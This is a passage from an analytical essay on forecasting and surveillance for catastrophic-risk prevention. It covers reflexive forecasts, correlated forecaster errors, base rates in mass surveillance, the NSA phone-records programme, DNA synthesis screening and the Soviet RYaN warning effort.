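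Few forecasters would wait until 2050 to be paid, so the system would score long-range claims provisionally. It could check them against interim indicators or compare them with other people's forecasts. Forecasters could also sell their stake in a claim, as traders sell futures contracts. But the price of a wheat future has to match the actual price of wheat when the contract expires, usually within months, whereas a claim about 2050 can't be settled for decades. Zhang and colleagues concede that noise and sentiment could dominate the claim's price until then.

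The system would also restart periodically, each time collecting the latest news, closing the forecasts that events had settled, retiring obsolete ones, and rerunning the simulation. Each restart would leave a dated copy, so researchers could later see what the system had predicted and why its predictions changed. This record may be the most useful part of the plan, since it would be valuable even if the simulation never worked.

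Zhang and colleagues aim only to show the future, not to intervene in it, but they concede that published forecasts could change the events they describe. They also concede that similar AI models could share errors, and that rich traders or the system's own operators could manipulate the system. They expect trouble with gambling laws and privacy, and worry that the forecasts would mostly reflect the views of privileged groups. In their timetable, participation reaches planetary scale only after 15 years or more, so in 2041 at the earliest. That is too late for one of the three crises if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about when superhuman AI will arrive.

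### Earlier attempts

The best-known attempt to model the whole world is World3, the computer model behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. It simulates how population, industry, food production, natural resources and pollution affect one another. *The Limits to Growth* compared runs of the model under different assumptions and concluded that if the world kept pursuing growth, output and eventually population would decline within a century or so. In the standard run, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to the website Resilience.

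It is hard to tell whether this was right. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four of the model's scenarios with data. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade, but only one ends in collapse. The scenario with the mildest decline fitted worst, though often by very little. Decades of good fit are therefore weak evidence of which future is coming, because the scenarios differ most after growth has stopped.

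*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted World3 to match recent data. The model still predicted collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. A newsletter article, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, points out that the new curve implied a significant slump by 2025 and that vehicle production did not follow it. Vehicles are only one industry, so this is weak evidence against the model. Some of its central quantities, such as the remaining stock of non-renewable resources, are also hard to check against available data (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, *Understanding Global Systems Today*, 2015). After half a century, people can still reasonably disagree about whether World3 works.

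FuturICT, a European research proposal, would have used far more data. Its "Planetary Nervous System" was to collect information from websites, sensors and smartphones, and its Living Earth Simulator was to combine models of finance, disease, crime and many other things. *New Ways to Promote Sustainability and Social Well-Being* (2013) calls the simulator a "Policy Wind Tunnel", where governments could test policies before adopting them.

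Its designers were more cautious about prediction than the names suggest. Paolucci, Kossman and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a Living Earth Simulator*, write that long-term forecasts are "simply not a goal". They compare society to a pile of sand that grows grain by grain. A large avalanche is certain to come, but nobody can reliably predict when, and tracking more grains would not prevent it. They would rather change how the pile builds up. Dirk Helbing, the project's scientific coordinator, likened the simulator to a weather forecast that gives probabilities a couple of days ahead, according to Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*

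FuturICT was one of six finalists for the European Union's largest research grants, worth up to a billion euros each over ten years. CORDIS's *Flagships of Science* reports that in January 2013 the European Commission chose projects on graphene and the human brain instead. Nobody built the simulator, so its accuracy is unknown.

The European Union did later pay for a model of the planet. Destination Earth began in 2022 and is meant to produce a digital replica of the Earth system by 2030. It has two "digital twins", or detailed simulations, one for adapting to climate change and one for extreme weather. Users can replay a record heatwave as it would unfold in a world 2 degrees warmer. The project's third phase runs until June 2028 (ECMWF, *Destination Earth moves into its third phase*, 2026). Demand looks modest so far. *EUMETSAT extends role in DestinE digital twin infrastructure* (Marchand,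 2026) reports just over 50 access requests in about a year for one set of the project's data-processing services.

Destination Earth is the only one of these three to have become a working public service. Its two simulations cover the physical Earth rather than politics or war, which makes the task easier because physicists know the equations and forecasting the weather does not change it.

### Can a published forecast be correct?

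People change their behavior when they hear a forecast, an effect called reflexivity. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper on election polls, showed that his conclusion does not follow.

Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and let *f*(*p*) be the actual probability of the event once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if *p* = *f*(*p*). The 1954 result is that at least one correct forecast exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump. On a graph, the curve of *f* starts on or above the diagonal line where *f*(*p*) = *p*, because *f*(0) cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it, because *f*(1)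 cannot be above 1. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the line somewhere, and the value of *p* at that point is a correct forecast.

Suppose that when a forecaster publishes a risk of *p*, the actual risk becomes *f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster announces that there is no danger, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 60 per cent. If the forecaster then publishes 60 per cent, people take enough precautions to halve the risk to 30 per cent, so that forecast is wrong too. The published forecast matches the actual risk when *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4, or 40 per cent.

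To find this number, the forecaster must know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must even know how far people will believe the forecast. If they respond only half as strongly as expected, *f*(*p*) becomes 0.6 − 0.25*p*. Publishing a forecast of 40 per cent then results in a risk of 50 per cent, and the correct forecast would have been 48 per cent.

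Forecasters can also learn by publishing forecasts and observing what happens. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can learn to make calibrated forecasts this way without knowing *f* in advance. The upper bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of events, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many events. This could work well for school dropouts or heart disease, where there are many cases to learn from, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

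### When no forecast is correct, or more than one is

Governments often act only once a forecast passes a threshold, which breaks the assumption of continuity. For example, a danger might have a 70 per cent chance of striking if the authorities do nothing. They act only if the published probability is above 50 per cent, and their action cuts the risk to 5 per cent.

| Published probability | Do the authorities act? | Actual risk |
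|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | No | 70 per cent |
| 50 per cent | No | 70 per cent |
| 51 per cent | Yes | 5 per cent |
| 70 per cent | Yes | 5 per cent |

No single number is correct. Anything up to 50 per cent is too low, and anything above it is too high.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around this by choosing at random. In this case, the forecaster would publish 50 per cent about 69 per cent of the time and slightly above 50 the rest of the time. The danger would then strike in about half of all cases, just as forecast. But the forecast would be useless, because it would be roughly 50 per cent whether the real risk was 70 or 5. Anyone living with the danger should prefer a forecaster who always published 70 per cent, which would be badly wrong but would keep the risk at 5 per cent.

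Some situations have the opposite problem, where more than one forecast can be correct. In a bank run, people do what they expect others to do. Suppose depositors panic if the published chance of a run is above 50 per cent and stay calm otherwise. If they panic, the actual chance is 90 per cent, and if they stay calm, it is 10 per cent. Then 10 and 90 per cent are both correct forecasts, because publishing either one makes it correct.

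This is a serious problem for Save 2050's aim of showing the future without intervening in it. Zhang and colleagues fear that a trusted but gloomy forecast could cause panic, a scramble for resources, or resignation. If a hopeful forecast would have proved equally correct, the operators decide the outcome by choosing which forecast to display. Displaying both would avoid the choice only if the public gave them equal attention.

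### Warnings that work

In the threshold example, suppose the forecaster publishes a 70 per cent risk of disaster on a hundred occasions, the authorities act every time, and about five disasters occur. The other 95 or so warnings look to the public like false alarms, and the forecaster seems to have exaggerated the danger fourteenfold. If the authorities come to share the public's view and stop acting, the risk returns to 70 per cent.

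Zhang and colleagues would reduce this problem with conditional forecasts, such as "70 per cent if nobody acts, and 5 per cent if the authorities do". Publishing these forecasts does not make them false, because each is conditional on a particular response.

Only one of the conditions comes true, though. If the authorities always act, the record can confirm the 5 per cent forecast but never the 70 per cent one. A sceptic who thinks the risk was 5 per cent all along, and the precautions a waste of money, would expect the same record. With floods or epidemics, researchers can compare places that took precautions with places that did not, although precautions can look useless because officials tend to act where the danger is greatest. When the danger is global, researchers have no second world for comparison.

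Forecasters can sometimes test the parts of a model separately. Paolucci and colleagues describe simulations of a flu pandemic like the one in 2009, with and without antiviral drugs for 30 per cent of people with symptoms. In the simulations, the drugs delayed the epidemic by several weeks. Nobody can observe the same pandemic with and without the drugs, but researchers can check the model's assumptions about travel, infection and treatment against other outbreaks. A conditional forecast about the first use of an unknown weapon would have far fewer testable parts.

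Paying forecasters for accuracy can discourage them from giving useful warnings. A common scoring method takes the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by being honest. In the threshold example, however, publishing 50 per cent gives an average score of 0.25, while publishing 51 per cent, the warning that cuts the risk from 70 to 5 per cent, gives a slightly worse score of 0.259.

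A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that an influential forecaster can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable as well as by being more accurate. This happens even in the smooth example, where the correct forecast was 40 per cent but the best score comes from publishing 42.5 per cent, which produces an actual risk of 38.75 per cent.

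### A million forecasters with the same blind spot

Combining forecasts usually helps because individual errors partly cancel out. They cancel much less when the forecasters make the same mistakes. If each forecast has a typical error σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If forecasts each have a typical error of 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to 2 points. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the error only to 14.2 points, and averaging a million reduces it only to 14.1, about the same as averaging two independent forecasts.

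This matters for Save 2050 because AI forecasts are now cheap. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a good one at about a dollar, so AI systems could easily supply most of the entries. Many of these systems have similar designs and learned from similar data. Zhang and colleagues argue that aggregation would then amplify shared blind spots, though they don't measure how strongly such errors are correlated. Human and AI forecasters have made the same mistake at least once, when both badly underestimated AI's chances of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

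One proposal is to pay more to forecasters whose predictions differ from the rest and to run several competing simulators. Random guesses also differ from the rest, so the extra pay should go to forecasters who are right when others are wrong. Identifying them requires questions whose outcomes are already known. Provisional scores, given before the outcome is known, are little help. If the system judges a claim about 2050 partly by comparing it with other forecasts, an error that most of the AI models share could keep earning good scores for years.

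### Why someone would want to move the number

The more people trust a forecast, the more there is to gain from distorting it. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied Intrade, a prediction market where people wagered more than 230 million dollars on the 2012 American election, and discussed one well-funded trader's apparent attempt to manipulate it. Defenders of such markets usually argue that manipulation is expensive, because other traders can bet against a distorted price and collect the manipulator's money when the result comes in.

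That defence is much weaker for a claim about 2050, because traders who correct the price might have to wait decades for their reward. A manipulator may not have to wait, since a company that sells protective equipment or a government that wants emergency powers could benefit as soon as people reacted to the forecast. If the authorities act when the published figure exceeds 50 per cent, the manipulator would only need to move it from 49 to 51.

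Zhang and colleagues recommend audits, human review of disputed results, and a guarantee that users can leave with the data and rules and start a rival system. That guarantee would limit a corrupt operator's power, but it could also leave a government with two systems, one publishing a forecast of 49 per cent and the other 51, and no settled outcomes for judging which to trust.

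## Could surveillance find the few dangerous people among billions?

Governments would learn from even a good global forecast only that someone, somewhere, was likely to attempt a devastating attack, and the police would still have to identify that person. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would do this by monitoring everyone, although nearly all of them would be harmless.

The base rate is the share of the searched population that the search is meant to find. Bostrom's rough figure of one undeterrable person in a million gives 8,000 among 8 billion, and this example assumes that all of them are plotting an attack. Two numbers describe a surveillance system's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of plotters it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people it flags.

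### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

Even an extremely accurate system, with a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would flag roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter it found. It would flag 7,920 of the 8,000 plotters, along with about 8 million innocent people. An alarm would still be informative, because it would raise the probability that someone is a plotter from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

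If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then for a rare danger

innocent people flagged per plotter found ≈ *f* / (*d* × *b*).

Raising *d* from 99 to 100 per cent lowers the ratio only from 1,010 to 1,000. Lowering it much further requires fewer false alarms or a population in which plotters are more common.

Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter caught. To reach that ratio, the false-alarm rate would have to be *f* = 100 × 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a tenth of the rate for the system above, but it would still put some 790,000 innocent people in jail, compared with the roughly 11 million people now in the world's prisons.

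The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system makes a judgement. The Panopticon's software would classify people's activities throughout the day. If the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate applied to each day rather than each year, there would be 8 million false alarms a day, and if they occurred at random, 31 per cent of humanity would set off at least one within a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). To keep the yearly rate at 1 in 10,000, the daily rate would have to be about 1 in 3.65 million.

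### The plotters it misses

The same system misses 80 plotters. Its operators could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but they would also flag more innocent people. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the system gives everyone a suspicion score and that the scores of plotters and of harmless people follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter found |
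|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 80 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 370 | 760,000 | 100 |

So if the operators reached Bostrom's ratio just by raising the threshold, they would miss more than four times as many plotters.

Even these figures assume a more accurate system than anyone could build soon. The hypothetical system would score a random plotter above a random harmless person about 99.99 per cent of the time. The civil war forecasts described earlier scored a little over 80 per cent on the same measure. With bell curves of the same shape, a surveillance system that scored 80 per cent would have to flag 87 per cent of humanity to catch 99 per cent of the plotters.

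How much the misses matter depends on the weapon. Missing 80 attackers may be tolerable if it takes hundreds to devastate civilization, but if one is enough, every attempt has to fail. If each attempt is independently stopped with probability *q*, the probability of stopping all *n* is *q*ⁿ.

Suppose all 80 missed plotters go ahead, and some later obstacle, such as an alert neighbour or a faulty weapon, has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that all 80 fail is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent, so at least one plotter would probably succeed even though the two defences each work 99 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 80, the later obstacle would have to work 99.87 per cent of the time.

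Surveillance would still have helped a great deal, because without it all 8,000 plotters would face the later obstacle and the chance of stopping them all would be practically zero. The attempts also might not be independent. If all 80 plotters followed the same recipe, they would all fail if it had a flaw and could all succeed if it worked.

### Why finding terrorists is harder than finding stolen credit cards

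Governments have tried much weaker versions of this search. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some American officials hoped that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large databases, would expose terrorists much as it helps banks spot stolen credit cards. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither a feasible nor a desirable goal.

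Banks looking for fraud have several advantages over counterterrorism agencies looking for terrorists. Customers soon report fraudulent purchases, so banks have plenty of confirmed examples for training their software. Their records are fairly complete and consistent. A false alarm usually leads only to a phone call, and a bank can tolerate some missed fraud. Counterterrorism agencies have few confirmed cases, and they generally don't know who in a database is a terrorist. They also have to link records from different databases, and each wrong match can put an innocent person under suspicion or hide a guilty one.

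The Council was most sceptical about searching for anything unusual. Without some idea of what a threatening pattern looks like, software finds mostly harmless oddities, and the Council expected investigators to exhaust themselves checking them. It thought searching for known patterns could work. Analysts can take a pattern from earlier attacks, or work out what an attack on a particular target would require. Even then, the Council wanted investigators to use the results only to decide where to investigate further, never as the sole grounds for an arrest or a search.

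The Council also reviewed attempts to read people's intentions from their behaviour and physiology. It found the scientific support strongest for simple states such as basic emotions, weak for deception, and nonexistent for terrorist intent. This weakens the case for the Panopticon only somewhat, because a camera worn around the neck could show someone assembling a bomb, whatever they were feeling. The Council considered capability easier to judge than intent. But the method works only if the software can recognise the steps of assembling that weapon.

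### What billions of phone records found

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting the nation's phone records in bulk in late 2001. The records showed the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine, Chairman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, describes how analysts used them. One of 22 officials first had to find reasonable grounds for linking a phone number to terrorism. Analysts could then look up every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each phone had contact with 100 others, the third step would reach a million numbers.

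The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that Medine chaired, had access to classified evidence and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records had helped somewhat in following up known suspects' contacts and in showing that foreign plots had no American connection, but they mostly duplicated what the FBI was collecting itself. Two of the five board members disagreed with part of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations.

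In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower programme, in which phone companies supplied records connected to particular targets. Even so, 11 targets produced more than 434 million call records in 2018, some of them duplicates, according to the news outlet FCW. The records covered more than 19 million phone numbers, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Between 2015 and 2019 the programme led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. The FBI then vetted one person, taking no further action, and opened one foreign intelligence investigation (Setzer 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

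This is only an indirect test of the Panopticon, because analysts started from numbers they already suspected and did not search the whole population for unknown plotters. They also had no recordings, and there may have been few plots to find. Still, the record undermines the assumption that collecting nearly everything will reveal much that ordinary investigators would miss.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

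The people who carried out the Tokyo subway attack would have looked harmless in most databases. The five men who released the sarin included a heart surgeon and three physics graduates. But their organization, Aum Shinrikyo, stood out. Japan had around 180,000 registered religious bodies, and very few of them can have been buying chemicals for nerve gas through dummy companies. Searching for that pattern would have been far easier than searching for disturbed physicists.

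Late in 1994 police scientists found residue from sarin production in soil near the cult's compound, and on 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* published the news. In response, the cult destroyed most of its sarin and disguised the plant as a shrine. In March, expecting a raid, it hurriedly made a new batch that was only about 30 per cent pure. Detection did not prevent the attack, but it led the cult to use a weaker weapon, which is probably one reason the attack did not kill many more people.

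In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. The anthrax infected 22 people, five of whom died, and 32,000 took antibiotics as a precaution, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong suspect, Steven Hatfill, a former army biodefence researcher whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". The government eventually paid him a settlement of $5.8 million.

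Genetic analysis meanwhile led investigators to a flask of spores at an army laboratory in Maryland. More than a hundred people had access to it, and laboratory records helped show that Hatfill was not one of them. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher who looked after the flask and had been helping with the investigation. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the case. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores used in the attack had come from.

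If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, universal surveillance might not have helped. Cameras would have shown him working with anthrax, which was his job. Entry records did show him spending unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory before the letters went out, but nobody had a reason to check the records then. But a panel of experts who later studied his psychiatric records concluded that they already contained enough to bar him from such work, if the army had looked at them.

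Checking the hundred or so people with access to a flask of a dangerous pathogen is a far smaller task than checking 8 billion. American laboratories that handle such pathogens now have to vet the staff who will work with them. But Bostrom points out that an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the rules focus on samples of microbes when information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

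### Checking each alarm again

Defenders of surveillance rightly point out that nobody needs to arrest the 8 million people falsely flagged. In the Panopticon, an officer would look at the footage first. Suppose that the officer's review, and then a full investigation, each clear 99 per cent of the innocent people still under suspicion and 5 per cent of the plotters.

| After | Innocent people still suspected | Plotters still suspected | Plotters missed so far |
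|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8,000,000 | 7,920 | 80 |
| Officer's review | 80,000 | 7,524 | 476 |
| Full investigation | 800 | 7,148 | 852 |

Two further checks reduce the number of innocent people flagged from a thousand per plotter to about one for every nine plotters. The first check would also be affordable. If each review took an hour, 8 million alarms a year would occupy about 4,500 officers. Even 8 million a day would take about 1.6 million officers. At the salary of 14,000 dollars assumed earlier, they would cost roughly 2 per cent of the Panopticon's budget. The National Research Council was right that false leads could overwhelm an ordinary agency, but Bostrom is imagining a far larger one.

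The low base rate of plotters is therefore not a decisive objection to universal surveillance. But the extra checks raise the number of plotters missed, from 80 to 852 in this example, because each check that can clear an innocent person can also clear a plotter.

The calculation also assumes that each check brings new evidence. But an officer may find a chemist's home laboratory suspicious for the same reason the software did. Bostrom suggests in a note that the software could send anonymized footage to 100 random citizens and alert the authorities if at least ten of them found it suspicious. If each citizen independently objected to 5 per cent of harmless footage and 20 per cent of plotters' footage, this would clear 97 per cent of the innocent and flag 99.8 per cent of the plotters. But the citizens' judgments would not be independent, because all 100 would be watching the same footage,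 and if building a bomb looks like repairing a lamp, it will look that way to all of them.

### Would better AI solve it?

AI has removed one obstacle that the National Research Council described in 2008. Most of the data specifically about terrorists consisted of free text, video and sound, which the software of the time handled badly. Current AI models can process all three. If they cut false alarms to one per million innocent people, the system would wrongly flag only about 8,000 people, roughly one for each plotter.

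If engineers ran a surveillance system on 3 million people known to be harmless and it raised no alarm, they could be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was no higher than one in a million. To be equally confident that it detected at least 99 per cent of plotters, they would need to run it on about 300 real plotters and catch every one. They could not do this for a kind of attack that nobody has attempted, because there would be no plotters to test the system on.

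As a substitute, the Council suggested hiding invented or historical cases, such as the records of the 11 September hijackers, in a large database and checking whether the software finds them. It considered passing this test necessary but not sufficient, since past cases do not represent unprecedented ones. The operators of a Panopticon could therefore learn fairly precisely how many innocent people it flagged but have little idea how many plotters it missed.

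### Do the stakes justify the mistakes?

Even a very inaccurate alarm can be worth acting on if the feared attack is terrible enough. If each of the 8,000 plotters has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people, the 7,920 plotters among the 8 million people flagged represent about 8 million expected deaths, or about one for each person flagged. Someone who counted only lives could reasonably favour locking up all 8 million.

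This argument is sound within limits, and it explains why Bostrom's ratio of a hundred to one isn't absurd. But it justifies detention only if no less drastic measure would work nearly as well, and an officer could clear most innocent people in an hour each. Detaining the people flagged also doesn't reduce the number of plotters who are missed, and the same high stakes make those plotters more dangerous. And people tend to judge both the stakes and the evidence badly when they are frightened. The Council's example is the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, for which the United States formally apologized in 1988.

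### How plotters adapt

Some plotters would learn what sets off an alarm and avoid it, which the arithmetic so far does not account for. If a tenth of the 8,000 halved their chance of detection, to about 50 per cent, the number missed would rise from 80 to about 470. Careful, well-informed plotters would be the most likely to escape, and they are probably also the most likely to build a weapon that works.

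The Council argued, however, that searching for known methods is worthwhile even when terrorists know about it, because it pushes them towards methods they have not tried before. Untried methods can go wrong, as Aum Shinrikyo's impure sarin shows. Such searches help most against attacks that are hard to carry out. They would help much less against "easy nukes", where plotters would have many simple alternatives.

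### Watching the suppliers of DNA instead

In *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, Leong (2020) proposed a compromise in which a system watches everyone but ignores everything except threats above a certain scale. One reader replied that governments would soon press to use it for other purposes, and preferred requiring suppliers to keep records, as American gun dealers must. That would mean watching a chokepoint (a scarce material, machine or supplier that a dangerous project must use) instead of everyone.

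A chokepoint helps because it raises the base rate. Synthetic DNA is the leading example. Companies make DNA and RNA to order for ordinary laboratory research, but somebody building a dangerous virus might need them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 customers place orders each year and ten of them are plotters. That is one in 10,000, a hundred times the base rate in the whole population. A screening system with the same 99 per cent detection rate and 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 100 innocent customers a year and miss a plotter about once in ten years. It would flag about ten innocent people per plotter instead of a thousand, with the same accuracy, and nobody would have to monitor the other 8 billion people.

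To screen an order for synthetic DNA, a company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems legitimate, and then fills, delays or refuses the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Scientists showed the need for screening in 2002, when they made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Screening software that companies could use voluntarily followed in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

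Many large companies screen, but others do not. Nearly all suppliers failed the MIT test that Amodei cites, which suggests that the voluntary system had many gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a 2030 target for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and another for 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

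NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes a stricter policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use software verified by a federal agency to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up a sequence. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA in a laboratory must block any job that verified software has not authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

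The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover private buyers. Two bills in Congress could close that gap, and researchers, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). But by ChinaTalk's count, about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, and an American law would not bind those that sell only outside the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

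Reporting a suspicious order may matter as much as refusing it. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that each of them catches a dangerous order 90 per cent of the time. An order sent to a random supplier then has a 28 per cent chance of getting through. If a refusal has no consequences, a plotter can keep trying, and the chance that at least one of five orders gets through is 81 per cent. If the first refusal brings the police, the plotter's chance of success stays at 28 per cent. Plotters who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the risk of being caught this way, so Joshua and colleagues also want companies and governments to keep plotters unsure which suppliers screen.

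DNA screening software needs constant maintenance. In October 2025 researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade screening in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies distributed fixes before the study was published, according to Hindustan Times. Chokepoints such as DNA suppliers are also easier to test than universal surveillance. Inspectors can send suppliers 300 test orders and count how many get through, whereas nobody can assemble 300 real plotters to test a surveillance system. The new American policy provides for such test orders.

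Governments can narrow the search only when they know what a weapon requires and the requirement is scarce, as with enriched uranium and perhaps the chips used to train AI. Leong argued that limited surveillance would probably fail once one person could kill thousands or even millions. If the weapon needed nothing scarce, the police would have to search for 8,000 dangerous people among 8 billion.

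## Has watching rival states made nuclear war less likely?

Only a few states have nuclear weapons, so governments that fear a nuclear attack can watch those states instead of searching billions of people. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other for more than forty years, the longest record of monitoring against a danger that could devastate civilization. No nuclear war happened, but that is weak evidence that monitoring helped. Individual episodes from those years are more informative, and in some of them the monitoring itself caused the alarm.

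### RYaN

In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers about RYaN, a secret effort to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. The name came from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise invasion of 1941 and knew NATO planned to deploy new American missiles in Europe from late 1983.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a computer model that was part of the effort. The model used 40,000 weighted data elements to score the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power, with the United States set at 100. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 its score was 45.

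The analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger, so the model measured relative strength and could not detect whether anyone in Washington intended to attack. A bad year for the Soviet economy could have moved the score towards the danger line even if American plans had not changed. The board could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership.

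The other part was a KGB checklist of 292 indicators, which included activity in the White House parking lot, the state of blood banks and the mass slaughter of cattle. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents files from the Stasi, the East German security service that worked with the KGB on RYaN. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree. Many of them would have suited a war before nuclear weapons, when countries needed weeks to mobilize. But about a third of American strategic forces were on permanent alert, and neither service had an agent who could report a decision to launch them.

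The KGB's reporting rules made its information less reliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that Moscow required officers to report alarming signs even when they doubted them. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. In an invented example, an officer free to use judgement would send an alarming report in 90 per cent of the months when NATO was preparing an attack and in 30 per cent of other months. Each report would justify tripling the estimated odds that NATO was preparing an attack. If orders from Moscow raised the 30 per cent to 85 per cent, each report would justify raising those odds by only 6 per cent. Readers who still treated each report as strong evidence would grow more frightened every month for no good reason.

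Counting indicators has a similar problem, because one harmless event can set off many of them. During NATO's exercises in the autumn of 1983, aircraft carried 16,000 American troops to Europe under radio silence, participants put on protective gear, and headquarters practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The catalogue listed all these kinds of signs. Three signs that each tripled the odds of an attack would together multiply them by 27 if they were independent, but these were not, because a single exercise explains all three. Schaefer and colleagues found no record of how many signs would have amounted to a warning, or of any weights given to them.

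Good information did not necessarily correct the fear either. The KGB and the Stasi both had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters and knew its crisis procedures in detail. NATO had designed these procedures to warn of a Soviet attack, but the two services decided that the procedures could be used equally well to prepare a Western one.

### How close was war in November 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations were already very bad, and in September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases, implying that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

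The advisory board concluded that the Soviet fear was real and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". Later releases support part of this conclusion. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, posted Soviet records showing that worry about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff. The National Security Archive (2025) also posted a memorandum in which Leonard Perroots, who had been intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, wrote that a Soviet air army had gone on an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. According to a press report in the Archive's collection, one squadron had an unexpected weight and balance problem, and American analysts inferred that its aircraft were carrying a load they had never carried before.

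The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, rejects the story that the Able Archer exercise nearly led to nuclear war. He points out that most of the evidence for it comes from Gordievsky's recollections, and that RYaN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Miles finds no sign in East European archives that Soviet leaders considered striking first. Russian memoirs describe the airliner shootdown as the dangerous episode of that year and do not mention Able Archer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that the reports do not prove the aircraft were loaded for nuclear war.

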